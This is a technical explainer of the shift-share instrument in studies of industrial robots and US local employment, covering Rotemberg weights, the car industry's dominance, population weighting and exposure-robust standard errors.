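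The estimate needs many industries because even randomly assigned robot growth can be correlated with other industry shocks by chance. With nineteen industries, this chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with 0.05 for 400 industries. These figures assume that all industries have equal weight, and the chance correlation is larger when a few dominate. Adding more zones does not help, because the number of industries stays at nineteen.

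The small number of industries also limits how well a researcher can check whether robot growth is correlated with other industry shocks. Within manufacturing, Acemoglu and Restrepo find a correlation of −0.39 between robot growth in Europe and the growth of American imports from China, and consider the two largely unrelated. With only thirteen manufacturing industries, the sample correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a value of −0.39 is consistent with no relation and also with a fairly strong one.

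More periods can sometimes make up for too few industries. In the online appendix to the guide, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) use the example of a study of American food aid and conflict, which has only one shift per year, the size of the American wheat harvest, but covers 1971 to 2006. Robot studies have far fewer periods. Acemoglu and Restrepo split their study period in two, which gives 38 industry shifts, but these amount to fewer than 38 separate draws if the same industries have the largest shifts in both periods. Robots from the 1990s may also still have been affecting employment after 2000, in which case an estimate for the later period would include part of the earlier effect.

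### The two checklists

The 2024 guide turns each argument into a list of steps. For exogenous shifts there are seven.

1. Describe an ideal experiment across industries that would avoid the bias. For robots, it would be a lottery that gives each industry a random improvement in robot technology, so that bakeries are as likely as car plants to get the best new machines.
2. Explain how the actual shifts approximate the lottery, and control for what separates them. Nobody observes technical progress in robotics by industry, so European adoption is a proxy for it. If some trait of an industry goes with both robots and job losses, the researcher controls for the share of local jobs in industries with that trait. Acemoglu and Restrepo do this for textiles and for paper and printing, which bought few robots and were shrinking because of Chinese imports, offshoring and digital media.
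3. Control for the sum of the shares if it differs between zones. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's shares cover only manufacturing, so a zone with more factories gets a higher value even if the shifts are random. When Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel added this control, separately for each period, the estimated effects of Chinese imports became smaller, especially for total employment.
4. Measure the shares at the start of the natural experiment, before the shifts can change them.
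5. Report how many shifts there are and how much they vary, as one would for any other sample.
6. Test whether the shifts, and not only the instrument, are related to earlier traits that might predict employment.
7. Compute standard errors that allow zones with similar industries to share unobserved shocks, and check that the estimate survives other reasonable choices.

The third step matters for robots too. Acemoglu and Restrepo's nineteen industries include services, so the shares should add up to about one, but factories have most of the robots. A zone with more manufacturing therefore tends to score higher on the instrument, whichever manufacturing industries automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the manufacturing share, which largely removes this problem. By the guide's reasoning, the control should come from 1970, the same year as the shares in the instrument, but theirs is from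 1990.

For exogenous shares the guide has five steps.

1. Ask whether the shares are tailored to the cause under study or would carry many other shocks.
2. Choose controls for the zones. With the total manufacturing share held constant, for example, the comparison is between car towns and other factory towns, rather than between factory towns and resorts.
3. Find out which shares drive the estimate, using Rotemberg weights.
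4. Test those shares, as well as the instrument, against earlier changes in employment and other characteristics of the zones.
5. Combine the shares in other ways, for instance by using one at a time. If all the shares are valid and a robot has the same effect everywhere, the estimates should agree. If they disagree, either some share is invalid or the effect differs between places, and the numbers alone cannot show which.

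Borusyak and colleagues call the argument from exogenous shifts a "non-starter" if there are too few shifts, and they say the same of the argument from exogenous shares if the cause is specific and the shares are generic. The robot design has both problems.

### What foreign adoption removes and what it leaves in

The instrument takes its shifts from European data and its shares from American data. This helps most clearly with union wage pressure, which can lead American carmakers both to buy robots and to cut jobs. If the shifts were American robot growth, they would tend to be largest in the industries with the worst labour relations, and the estimate would be biased even with a thousand industries. Using European robot growth removes this link between the shifts and American labour relations.

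Using foreign adoption prevents American shocks from causing the measured robot growth, but the two can still coincide. Union pressure reduces employment in American car towns, where the instrument is highest because European carmakers bought many robots too. In the invented example, the error of 0.2% per robot would remain even if the 5% cut in car jobs were entirely American in origin. With many industries, such coincidences would average out, since some industries with union trouble would have many robots in Europe and others few. A researcher cannot count on that with only nineteen industries and cars far ahead of most of them in robot adoption.

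Shocks that reach the same industry in all rich countries are harder to deal with, because they can affect both European robot adoption and American jobs. These shocks may come from demand, trade or technology.

Suppose fuel prices rise and drivers in both America and Europe buy fewer cars. Carmakers on both continents may install robots to save money, while American plants also lay off workers because they sell less. The estimate would then wrongly attribute some of these layoffs to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo have some evidence against this explanation. In the American industries that adopted the most robots (cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products), value added grew by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007, so demand does not appear to have collapsed.

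Trade can bias the estimate in either direction. If cheap Chinese metal goods lead Italian and American producers to both automate and shrink, robots look more harmful than they are. Textile firms in rich countries lost business to China but bought few robots. Their job losses fell on zones with low exposure to robots, which makes robots look less harmful.

Other technology may spread alongside robots. If metalworking firms on both continents bought computer-controlled machine tools in the same years, the estimate would include the jobs that those tools replaced. Growing output does not rule this out, since an industry can expand while any labour-saving machinery reduces its workforce.

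European robot adoption might also affect American jobs directly, which would make it an invalid instrument. A French carmaker that automates can cut its prices and take customers from American firms, which then need fewer workers whether or not they buy robots themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this risk, particularly for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, and check whether their estimates change when they control for it.

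Another reason to think that European adoption mostly reflects technology is that it closely follows Graetz and Michaels's index of the share of an industry's occupations with tasks that robots can do. This makes it less likely that robot purchases were mainly a response to distress, but it does not show that industries with such tasks were otherwise on the same course as the rest.

### Which argument the robot studies use

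Acemoglu and Restrepo use both arguments. They reason about shifts when they describe European adoption as a way to isolate advances in technology, and about shares when they defend the 1970 shares. Their checks also draw on both approaches, with Rotemberg weights from Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift and a correction to the standard errors from Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel.

In their 2026 study of disability benefits, Altindag and colleagues state explicitly that the condition concerns the 1970 shares, given the zones' baseline characteristics and census divisions. They also report that neither the instrument nor the industry shifts are systematically related to the zones' earlier characteristics. So they rely on the argument that the 2024 guide rejects for industry shares, and support it partly with a test suited to the argument based on shifts.

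Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think it unlikely that both arguments hold in the same study, and advise researchers to choose one, explain why and defend it. They also suggest how to tell which one a study depends on. If its author explains the design with two industries, or stresses what happened in a particular one, the study relies on the shares, because the argument from exogenous shifts requires many industries. Robot studies fit this description, as nearly every account of them, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's, emphasizes the car industry.

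Their test of the Chinese import study shows the risk of relying on shares. Places with more of the industries that mattered most to the estimate were on different paths beforehand, and other ways of combining the shares gave substantially different estimates.

Nineteen industries are too few for the averaging that exogenous shifts require. The robot estimate therefore depends mainly on the assumption that, if robots had not spread, employment in car-making zones would have grown at the same rate from 1990 to 2007 as in zones of similar population and manufacturing share in the same part of the country. A strong first stage is not evidence for this assumption.

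## Running the regression and choosing weights and samples

The simplest way to use the instrument is to regress the change in employment on it directly, without any American robot data. Economists call this the reduced form:

change in employment ratio(c) = b × Instrument(c) + controls(c) + error(c)

Acemoglu and Restrepo run a long-differences regression with one observation for each of the 722 commuting zones, the change from 1990 to 2007.

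### The baseline estimate

The outcome is the number of private-sector employees as a percentage of the zone's population. It leaves out public employees and the self-employed, but results with broader measures are similar. The figures for 1990 and 2000 come from the census. For 2007, Acemoglu and Restrepo pool three years of the American Community Survey, a smaller yearly survey, to get a larger sample. They stop in 2007 to keep the Great Recession out of the estimate.

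The robot data cover fourteen years and the employment data seventeen, so they count only seven-tenths of the change in the 1990s:

change(c) = [y(c, 2007) − y(c, 2000)] + 0.7 × [y(c, 2000) − y(c, 1990)]

With the full set of controls, b is −0.448, with a standard error of 0.059. If one zone's exposure rose by one robot per thousand workers more than another's, its employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.45 percentage points relative to the other. The controls cover the zone's census division, its population and demographic mix in 1990, its share of manufacturing jobs, its exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs. Because the outcome is a change, controlling for the share of graduates, for example, allows places with many graduates to have their own employment trend. With controls for census divisions alone, b is −0.445, with a standard error of 0.094, so the other controls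 barely change the estimate but make it more precise.

Dividing b by the first-stage coefficient of 1.15 gives the effect of an American robot:

−0.448 / 1.15 = −0.39

This is the two-stage least squares estimate. Its standard error is 0.091, whereas dividing 0.059 by 1.15 gives 0.051. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the first-stage coefficient of 1.15. The first-stage F-statistic of 33.62 implies a standard error of about 0.2 for that coefficient.

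In the invented example, Zone A's exposure is 4.75 robots per thousand workers higher than Zone B's. The reduced form predicts that Zone A's employment ratio falls by 4.75 × 0.448, or 2.1 percentage points, relative to Zone B's. The two-stage route gives the same answer, since the predicted gap in US exposure is 5.46 and the effect is 5.46 × 0.39. If Zone A has 100,000 residents, it has about 2,100 fewer private-sector jobs than if its ratio had changed as Zone B's did. Among real places, the predicted gap is about 0.45 points between Pittsburgh and Omaha and about four points between Detroit and West Palm Beach, but the second figure depends on the relationship staying linear far beyond the range in which most zones lie.

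The employment-to-population ratio also understates job losses if workers who lose their jobs leave the zone, because population falls along with employment. In one version of the regression, total employment falls by 2% for each additional robot per thousand workers. A lower employment ratio accounts for 1.5 percentage points of this and a smaller population for 0.5. The population response is imprecise and varies across specifications, so the split is approximate.

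### Why weight by population

Acemoglu and Restrepo weight each zone by its 1990 population. If x̃(c) and ỹ(c) are the parts of the instrument and the employment change that the controls do not explain, and w(c) is the weight, the estimate is

b = Σ w(c) x̃(c) ỹ(c) / Σ w(c) x̃(c)²

A zone's influence on the result thus depends on its population and on the square of the gap between its actual exposure and the exposure predicted by its other characteristics. A zone with a gap of eight robots per thousand workers has 64 times the influence of an equally populous zone with a gap of one. Detroit is both extremely exposed and very populous.

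Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, distinguish three reasons to weight when estimating a causal effect, and find that each sometimes does not apply. One is to correct for sample selection related to the outcome, which is irrelevant here because the 722 zones cover the whole mainland.

Another reason to weight by population is precision. The employment figures for a zone of 30,000 people come from a small sample and are noisy, so it makes sense to give them less weight than the figures for Chicago. But local employment also changes because of shocks the regression does not explain, such as a plant closure or a new prison, and these don't necessarily shrink in proportion to population. If they are about as large everywhere, weighting discards useful information from small places and can make the estimate less precise, as the World Bank's blog Development Impact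 points out. In the robot data, weighting seems to help, since it halves the standard error from 0.118 to 0.059. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight on Detroit, whose unusual exposure makes the slope look more precisely measured.

The remaining reason is that robots may have different effects in different places. Weighting by population then brings the estimate closer to the effect on the average person, which suits a question about how many jobs were lost nationwide. An unweighted regression is closer to the effect on the average place, so it is better for studying what happens to a typical town when its factories automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo weight their two-stage estimates because they use them to calculate national effects.

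### Which average the estimate describes

Even with population weights, a regression does not give the exact effect on the average person, because it relies more on places where exposure varies more. If two groups of zones have the same average exposure, for example, the regression gives more weight, relative to population, to the group in which exposure varies more.

| Group | Zones | Share of population | Variance of exposure | Effect per robot |
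|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cities | 100 | 70% | 4 | −0.4 |
| Small areas | 600 | 30% | 1 | −0.8 |

The effect on the average person is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, a loss of 0.52 points. The weighted regression instead gives 0.44, because it weights each group by its population share times the variance of its exposure. The average place loses 0.74 points, but the unweighted regression gives 0.64. Both regressions give large cities extra weight because exposure varies most among them.

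In a shift-share design, the industry shares also affect the average. In the appendix to their 2024 guide, Borusyak and colleagues allow the effect to differ by place and by industry, and find that without population weights the estimate gives each combination of zone c and industry i the weight

π(c, i) × s(c, i)² × σ²(i)

Here π(c, i) is how strongly the shift moves the cause in that zone and industry, s(c, i) is the local share of jobs, and σ²(i) is the variance of the industry's shift. Because the share is squared, a zone with 20% of its jobs in car plants gets 400 times the weight of a zone with 1% in the car industry's part of the estimate. Industries that cluster in a few places get more weight than industries of the same size that are spread evenly. The robot estimate therefore mostly describes the effect of robots in places that specialised in robot-using industries. If a robot reduces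 employment more in a car town than in a city with many other employers, for example, the estimate overstates the job losses elsewhere.

The formula assumes that shifts are as good as random and uncorrelated with one another, which is hard to defend with nineteen industries. If the design relies on the shares instead, as the robot design mostly does, some of the true effects can get negative weights, in which case the estimate is not a proper average of them and could lie outside their range. This is not a problem if a robot has the same effect everywhere, so it matters how similar the estimates are across samples and regression weights.

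Effects can also change over time. Altindag and colleagues, who weight by 2000 population, find that the employment effect in their 2004 to 2016 data is negative at first and positive later.

### How the estimate changes

Acemoglu and Restrepo report the reduced form with and without weights, and without the ten most exposed zones. They also report stacked differences, which use two changes per zone (1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007), both expressed as seven-year changes. The table gives the effect on the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

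| Sample and weights | Long differences | Stacked differences | Stacked, with zone trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zones, weighted | −0.448 (0.059) | −0.551 (0.052) | −0.508 (0.079) |
| Without the ten most exposed zones, weighted | −0.572 (0.138) | −0.702 (0.150) | |
| All zones, unweighted | −0.516 (0.118) | −0.743 (0.092) | −1.007 (0.116) |

All eight estimates are negative and at least four standard errors from zero. Their size is less stable than their sign, and the largest in magnitude is more than twice the baseline.

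If a robot had the same effect everywhere and the regression were correctly specified, the weighted and unweighted estimates would differ only by chance. In long differences the gap is 0.07, about half of what sampling error alone could easily produce. In stacked differences with zone trends the gap is 0.50, more than three times the combined standard error. This comparison is rough because it treats the two estimates as independent when they come from the same data, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

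Leaving out the ten most exposed zones increases the estimated loss from 0.448 to 0.572, so the negative result does not depend on them. The standard error more than doubles, because much of the information comes from those zones. The two estimates are not directly comparable as measures of the loss per American robot, because the first stage may differ between the samples. In a draft of the study, which used a different version of the instrument, Acemoglu and Restrepo found a first-stage coefficient of 2.026 for all zones and 1.083 without the most exposed zones. The reduced-form estimate for employment stayed about the same, so the implied loss per American robot almost doubled.

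The first stage also matters when comparing periods. The two-stage estimate for 2000 to 2007 is −0.585, 50% larger in magnitude than the −0.39 for 1990 to 2007. But the first-stage coefficient for 2000 to 2007 is 0.75, which implies a reduced form of 0.75 × −0.585 = −0.44, almost the same as for 1990 to 2007. Nearly all of the apparent increase in damage per robot comes from dividing by a smaller first-stage coefficient.

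### Long and stacked differences

Stacked differences use information on timing that long differences discard. Robot adoption sped up after 2000 in the car industry but not in shipbuilding. If robots reduce employment, employment growth in car towns should therefore have fallen from the first period to the second, relative to shipbuilding towns.

To isolate this, a researcher can add a separate intercept for each zone, which allows every zone its own steady trend. With two periods, the regression then amounts to

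[Δy(c, 2) − Δy(c, 1)] = b × [z(c, 2) − z(c, 1)] + controls(c) + error(c)

where Δy is the change in the employment ratio in each period and z is the rise in exposure. A town that lost jobs at the same rate throughout contributes nothing to the estimate, however many robots it received. Only towns where the growth of exposure sped up or slowed down are informative.

Borusyak and colleagues note that because the industry shares stay fixed at their 1970 values, zone intercepts also absorb any industry-wide influence that is constant over time. A steady decline of the textile industry, for example, can no longer affect the result. The weighted estimate with trends is −0.508, close to the others, which is good evidence that the baseline does not merely reflect places that were in long-term decline. However, the trends do not absorb an industry shock that changes between the periods. If American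 carmakers had worse problems after 2000 for reasons other than robots, those problems would coincide with robot adoption, and this regression would attribute the resulting job losses to robots.

If no controls vary between periods, the ordinary stacked estimate must lie between the long-differences estimate and the one with zone trends, because it averages the two kinds of variation they use. The unweighted stacked estimate of −0.743 does lie between the other two, −0.516 and −1.007. The weighted estimate of −0.551 is slightly outside the range of −0.448 to −0.508, presumably because some controls, such as Chinese imports, change between periods.

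### Why the last estimate is twice as large

The unweighted estimate with zone trends implies that one more robot per thousand workers lowers employment in a typical zone by one percentage point. Several explanations are possible, and the published numbers help narrow them down.

The unweighted long-differences estimate is only slightly larger than the weighted one, which is evidence against the explanation that robots hurt small places more. A town with one large plant has few other employers to take on laid-off workers, and counting all zones equally gives such towns more influence, so a larger effect there should make this unweighted estimate much larger than the weighted one too. For the explanation to hold, small places would need to be especially sensitive to an acceleration in robot adoption, rather than to robots in general, and there is no obvious reason for that.

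**Robots take time to affect employment.** Suppose a robot lowers the employment ratio by 0.4 points in the period when it arrives and by another 0.2 in the next. If every zone's exposure rises twice as much in the second period as in the first, the two increases differ by the size of the first. The regression with zone trends then gives −0.6, not −0.4, because it attributes the delayed losses from the 1990s to the robots of the 2000s. When shifts are correlated over time, Borusyak and colleagues suggest either including earlier exposure as a separate variable, with shares from before the shifts began, or using only the part of each shift that earlier shifts do not predict. Both are hard to do with nineteen industries and two periods. Delay also does not explain the gap between the two estimates with trends, because it should make both larger in magnitude.

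The exposure measure contains errors. Random errors in the shares of small zones would pull the unweighted estimate towards zero.

**The year 2000 was unusual in some small towns.** This explanation fits the pattern better. Written out, the left side of the regression with zone trends is

y(2007) − 1.7 × y(2000) + 0.7 × y(1990)

so employment in 2000 counts with a weight of −1.7. In the long difference its weight is only −0.3. If small industrial towns had a temporary boom at the end of the 1990s, their later return to normal would look like a large loss in the regression with trends, but would barely affect the long difference. For every additional robot per thousand workers in the acceleration of exposure, a boom of 0.3 points in 2000 would be enough to account for the entire gap, since 0.3 × 1.7 is 0.5. Large cities have more varied economies and may have had smaller booms of this kind,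 which would explain why the weighted estimate does not move.

No published estimate confirms this, and one check is evidence against it. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that their results hold when they control for the initial level of employment, which should account for places returning to normal after an unusually good year. A direct test would be to estimate the regression separately for large and small zones, and repeat it with employment in 1999 or 2001 in place of 2000. Until someone does this, −1.007 is the least reliable of the eight numbers, and a reduced-form effect between 0.45 and 0.75 points is a fairer summary of the others.

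### Outliers

A regression can also depend on a few unusual observations. Acemoglu and Restrepo try four ways to limit the influence of such observations and report that the results hold in each.

They leave out Detroit, the most exposed zone. This is a milder check than leaving out the ten most exposed zones, but it is useful on its own because Detroit is so much larger than places such as Alpena or Sault Ste. Marie.

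They remove every zone whose residual, the gap between its actual and predicted employment change, is more than 1.95 standard deviations from zero. This guards against unusual outcomes rather than unusual robot exposure. But removing the zones that fit worst makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

They use a robust regression, which keeps every zone but gives less weight to those that would otherwise have an outsized effect on the slope. Finally, they estimate a median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of the sum of squared errors used in ordinary regression. An error ten times as large therefore counts ten times as much, rather than a hundred times.

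These checks rule out one city or a few outliers as the source of the negative estimate. They would not detect a shock that many car towns share, because none of those towns would be an outlier.

### Wages

Wages also fell in exposed zones. In long differences, one more robot per thousand workers is associated with hourly wages 0.88% lower in the reduced form and 0.77% lower in the two-stage estimate, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.15. The average wage rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs, so Acemoglu and Restrepo compare wages within 250 groups defined by age, sex, education and race. The wage estimates vary more than the employment estimates. The weighted stacked estimate is −1.44%, and the unweighted one with zone trends is −2.65%, three times the baseline. Across all workers, the losses are statistically significant only below the 35th percentile of the wage distribution.

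## Dependence on the car industry and the standard errors

The negative estimate holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out Detroit or the ten most exposed zones. But many of the remaining zones also have car plants, and a slump in demand for American cars would hit them all at once. This could bias the estimate and make the standard errors too small, because zones that share a shock are not independent observations.

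### Rotemberg weights

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift measure the dependence on single industries with Rotemberg weights, named after the economist Julio Rotemberg. They start from the fact that a shift-share estimate combines the estimates a researcher would get by using each industry's share, alone, as the instrument. In the notation of the industry-level regression (y for employment changes and x for US exposure, both net of the controls, w for zone weights, s for shares and g for European robot growth), the estimate with industry i's share as the only instrument is

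β(i) = Σ w(c) s(c, i) y(c) / B(i), where B(i) = Σ w(c) s(c, i) x(c)

and both sums run over zones. The full estimate is then

estimate = Σ α(i) β(i), where α(i) = g(i) B(i) / Σ g(k) B(k)

and α(i) is the Rotemberg weight. The weights sum to one. An industry gets a large weight if its robot use grew fast and if zones with more of that industry have much higher US exposure than other zones.

The weights show how much a bad instrument can distort the result. If something other than robots hurt car towns and biased the car-only estimate by 0.1 points, the full estimate would be biased by 0.1 points times the weight on cars.

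In the invented example, Zones A and B differ in exposure only through cars. Cars therefore have a weight of one, and changes in the plastics industry cannot affect the estimate.

A weight can also be negative. Suppose a third zone of equal size, Zone C, resembles B but has 10% of its jobs in electronics, where robots rose by 8 per thousand workers. Its exposure is 1.85, against 5.80 in A and 1.05 in B. The average is 2.90, so C is below average even though its electronics plants bought many robots. Across the three zones, a larger electronics share goes with lower exposure, so B(i) is negative for electronics. If US exposure equals the instrument, the weights are 1.065 for cars and −0.065 for electronics.

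A negative weight does no harm if all the shares are valid and a robot has the same effect everywhere, because every β(i) is then the same number. Otherwise, a higher β(i) for the negatively weighted industry lowers the overall estimate. If the true effect is −0.4 and Zone C loses an extra point of employment for reasons unrelated to robots, the estimate becomes −0.32, making robots look less harmful, because Zone C has below-average exposure. *Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs* (2024) finds that when effects differ between places, shift-share estimates can also easily give some of those effects negative weights. Ruling this out would require the shares of different industries to be uncorrelated, which is impossible if they add up to one.

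### How much weight cars have

Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry's share of employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure between commuting zones. The industry's Rotemberg weight is between 50% and 90% in their long-differences regressions, the highest of any industry. In stacked differences the weight is also large, but only for 2000 to 2007, when carmakers sped up their adoption of robots. They concede that their estimates may therefore be sensitive to other shocks that hit car-making areas in those years.

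Altindag and colleagues publish the weights of all nineteen industries for their study of 2004 to 2016, which uses different years and more controls.

| Industry | Rotemberg weight |
|---|---|
| Cars | 1.295 |
| Basic metals | 0.085 |
| Minerals | 0.012 |
| Services | 0.000 |
| Electronics | −0.086 |
| Industrial machinery | −0.083 |
| Miscellaneous manufacturing | −0.050 |
| Food and drink | −0.050 |
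| Plastics and chemicals | −0.035 |
| Ten industries with smaller negative weights, together | −0.097 |

The positive weights sum to 1.392 and the negative weights to −0.401, so the absolute weights sum to 1.793. The car industry's weight of 1.295 is 72% of the absolute total and 93% of the positive total. The plastics and electronics industries bought many robots, but their weights are negative for the same reason as in Zone C.

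Altindag and colleagues also calculate an effective number of industries, the number of equally weighted industries that would give the same concentration. They square each industry's share of the total weight, add the squares and take the inverse. Using absolute weights, cars contribute 0.722², or 0.522, and the other eighteen industries together about 0.009. The inverse of 0.531 is 1.9, which they round to two. Even two overstates how many industries matter, because much of the excess over one comes from small negative weights spread over many industries. With the positive weights alone, the effective number is about 1.15.

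This concentration partly reflects where robots were installed. According to IFR figures that Altindag and colleagues cite, carmakers accounted for 81% of new American installations between 2004 and 2016, because they make long runs of identical products, which repay the fixed cost of setting up a robot.

### Do robots outside the car industry have the same effect?

Acemoglu and Restrepo check whether the car industry alone produces their result by splitting the instrument into exposure from cars and exposure from the remaining eighteen industries. They estimate a separate coefficient on each part in a single reduced-form regression. The table gives the long-difference results for the employment-to-population ratio, with standard errors in parentheses.

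| Specification | Cars | Other industries | p-value for equality | Both together | Implied weight of cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census divisions only, weighted | −0.429 (0.078) | −0.505 (0.210) | 0.69 | −0.445 | 79% |
| All controls, weighted | −0.459 (0.065) | −0.370 (0.117) | 0.42 | −0.448 | 88% |
| All controls, unweighted | −0.571 (0.153) | −0.451 (0.133) | 0.47 | −0.516 | 54% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. The coefficient on total exposure is a weighted average of the two separate coefficients, and the weight on cars is the industry's Rotemberg weight in the reduced form. In the baseline, −0.448 lies 88% of the way from −0.370 to −0.459. The unweighted regression gives Detroit no more influence than a small town, so it depends on cars much less, and its estimate is no smaller.

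The test of equality is only weak evidence that robots have the same effect inside and outside the car industry, because it could easily miss a twofold difference. A difference of 0.089 with a p-value of 0.42 implies that the standard error of the difference is about 0.11. If a robot outside the car industry had half the effect of one inside it, the test would reject equality only about 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of rejection, the true gap would have to be about 0.31 points, which would leave an effect of only 0.15 outside the car industry.

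The coefficient for the other industries matters more than the test. It is −0.370, about three standard errors from zero, so car towns alone do not account for the negative employment estimate. The evidence on wages is weaker. Outside the car industry, one more robot per thousand workers is associated with 0.72% lower wages in long differences (standard error 0.33). In stacked differences, the estimate is −1.14% (standard error 0.74), which is compatible with no effect.

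Holding exposure through cars constant in the regression also doesn't fully separate towns that depend on the car industry from those that don't. Plants that make plastic parts, metal products or basic metals often supply carmakers, so a slump in car sales affects towns that have no car plant. Exposure through cars does not measure how much a town's other factories sell to carmakers.

Altindag and colleagues try other ways of removing the car industry's influence. Their outcome is applications for federal disability benefits, so these checks test the design but don't directly measure effects on jobs. In their baseline, one more robot per thousand workers lowers applications by 8.2 per 100,000 working-age residents, with a standard error of 2.8. The estimated reduction is 8.7 when they control for the change in the car industry's share of local employment between 2004 and 2016, and 8.8 when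 they sort zones into four groups by their 1970 car share and allow each group its own trend.

Both checks have limits. If robots eliminate jobs in car plants, the change in car employment is partly a result of robots, and controlling for it removes some of the effect that the regression should measure. The group trends, by contrast, remove too little. The top group contains both Detroit and towns with a moderate number of car workers, so a slump that eliminates jobs in proportion to a town's car share would still hurt Detroit more than the rest of the group. The first stage is stronger with these trends than without them (an F-statistic of 3,039 against 2,256), which suggests that most of the car-driven variation remains.

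### Why clustering by state can mislead

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary by chance. It depends on the residuals, the parts of the employment changes that the regression does not explain, and on whether they are correlated across zones. A hundred zones with low residuals because of one shock provide far less information than a hundred zones with separate shocks.

The standard errors reported so far are clustered by state, which allows any correlation between the residuals of zones in the same state but assumes none between zones in different states. This is reasonable for a state tax increase or a regional housing slump, but not for a shock to an industry spread across states. Of the ten most exposed zones in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, seven are in Michigan, two in Ohio and one in Delaware. Clustering by state treats job losses in Wilmington as independent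 of those in Detroit, although a fall in car sales may have caused both.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019), in *Shift-Share Designs*, test how much this matters with a placebo exercise. They keep the actual changes in employment and wages in the 722 commuting zones between 2000 and 2007 and the 1990 employment shares of 396 manufacturing industries, but replace each industry's shift with a random number. They build the shift-share variable from these numbers, regress the outcomes on it and test at the 5% level whether the effect is zero. They do this 30,000 times, drawing new numbers each time. The random numbers cannot have affected employment or wages, so a sound test should find an effect in about 5% of the samples.

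| Outcome | Actual spread of the estimates | Typical state-clustered standard error | False positives, no clustering | False positives, clustered by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 2.00 | 0.92 | 48.5% | 38.1% |
| Manufacturing employment | 1.88 | 0.76 | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Other employment | 0.94 | 0.67 | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Average weekly wage | 2.66 | 1.33 | 47.3% | 34.2% |

Random numbers would appear to have a statistically significant effect on employment in more than 36% of these data sets. Clustering by state helps a little, but the standard error for the employment rate is still less than half what it should be.

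Adão and colleagues explain the result with a model in which every industry experiences many shocks and the researcher observes only one of them. The others end up in the residual, and each affects a zone in proportion to the industry's share of local jobs. The residual therefore contains shift-share sums built from the same shares as the variable under study. Two zones with similar industries have similar exposure and similar residuals, even if they are far apart.

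### Exposure-robust standard errors

The remedy of Adão and colleagues is to group the residuals by industry. In the simplest case, without controls or population weights, they compute for each industry

R(i) = Σ s(c, i) û(c)

where û(c) is the residual of zone c. R(i) is large if the zones with much of industry i did unusually well or badly together. The standard error is then the square root of

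Σ g(i)² R(i)² / [Σ z(c) x(c)]²

where z(c) is the instrument. If every zone had only one industry, this would be the same as clustering by industry, so that all car towns formed one cluster and all textile towns another. The formula allows any pattern of correlation between the residuals. In return, the shifts must be as good as random and independent across industries, and there must be many of them.

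These standard errors bring the false positive rate close to 5% in the placebo exercise with 396 industries. In Autor, Dorn and Hanson's study of Chinese imports, they widen the confidence intervals by 23% to 66%, but the effects remain statistically significant.

Acemoglu and Restrepo recompute their standard errors with a similar procedure from Borusyak and colleagues and find no systematic difference from the state-clustered ones. They suggest that their controls already absorb the most important industry shocks, such as Chinese imports and the decline of textiles and printing. This is possible, but the corrected errors may instead be too small, since the method requires many industries and this design has nineteen, dominated by one.

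The formula shows why a dominant industry is a problem. The regression chooses the coefficient so that the residuals are uncorrelated with the instrument, which means that Σ z(c) û(c) is zero. Since the instrument is a sum over industries, this implies

Σ g(i) R(i) = 0

The standard error adds up the squares of these terms. The restriction that the terms sum to zero hardly matters if there are hundreds of industries of similar importance. But if only cars had any robot growth, the only term would have to be zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero even though the estimate was still uncertain. With cars dominant and the other industries small, the car term can be no larger than the other terms combined, so the formula understates the uncertainty from the industry that matters most.

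Altindag and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. Their exposure-robust standard errors are far smaller than their state-clustered ones, which they take as a sign that the exposure-robust errors understate uncertainty rather than that the estimates are more precise. They report state-clustered errors throughout but do not claim that these are right, since the concentration in cars can distort them too.

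Adão and colleagues offer a second version of their standard errors, which uses the residuals that would remain if the hypothesis under test were true. Those residuals don't have to satisfy the restriction, so the car term cannot vanish in the same way. In a placebo exercise with only twenty industries, state clustering gave 56.1% false positives, the first version of their errors 12% and the second about 5%. However, the exercise gave these industries random shifts of similar size, whereas the actual rise in robots was far larger in the car industry than in most others. The review *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) describes the approach as averaging over "many negligibly small shocks", which doesn't fit the rise in car robots.

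### Inference with few industries

Alvarez, Ferman and Oliveira (2022), in *Randomization Inference Tests for Shift-Share Designs*, propose a method that does not need many industries. To test whether the effect of robots equals some value b, a researcher would

1. subtract b times US exposure from each zone's employment change, which leaves what robots would not explain if b were true;
2. draw an artificial set of industry shifts and build an artificial instrument from it;
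3. compute the test statistic with that instrument, using the second version of the exposure-robust errors;
4. repeat this thousands of times and reject b if the statistic from the real shifts lies in the tails of the artificial ones.

The values of b that the test does not reject form a confidence interval. The test is exact with any number of industries if a robot has the same effect everywhere and the artificial shifts come from the same distribution as the real ones, except possibly for its scale. A researcher who does not want to guess that distribution can shuffle the real shifts among the industries if they are independent draws from one distribution, or flip the signs of their deviations from a known average if the distribution is symmetric. With many industries, the test remains valid under weaker assumptions.

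None of these options fits robots well. Shuffling assumes that the surge in car robots could as easily have happened in textiles or agriculture, but robots spread fastest in industries whose tasks they could do. Flipping signs assumes that a very small shift was as likely as the very large one in cars. Shuffling may also be uninformative, because if only the car shift is large, a shuffle simply changes which of the nineteen industries receives it. Even if cars then gave the most extreme result, the p-value would be one in nineteen, or 5.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

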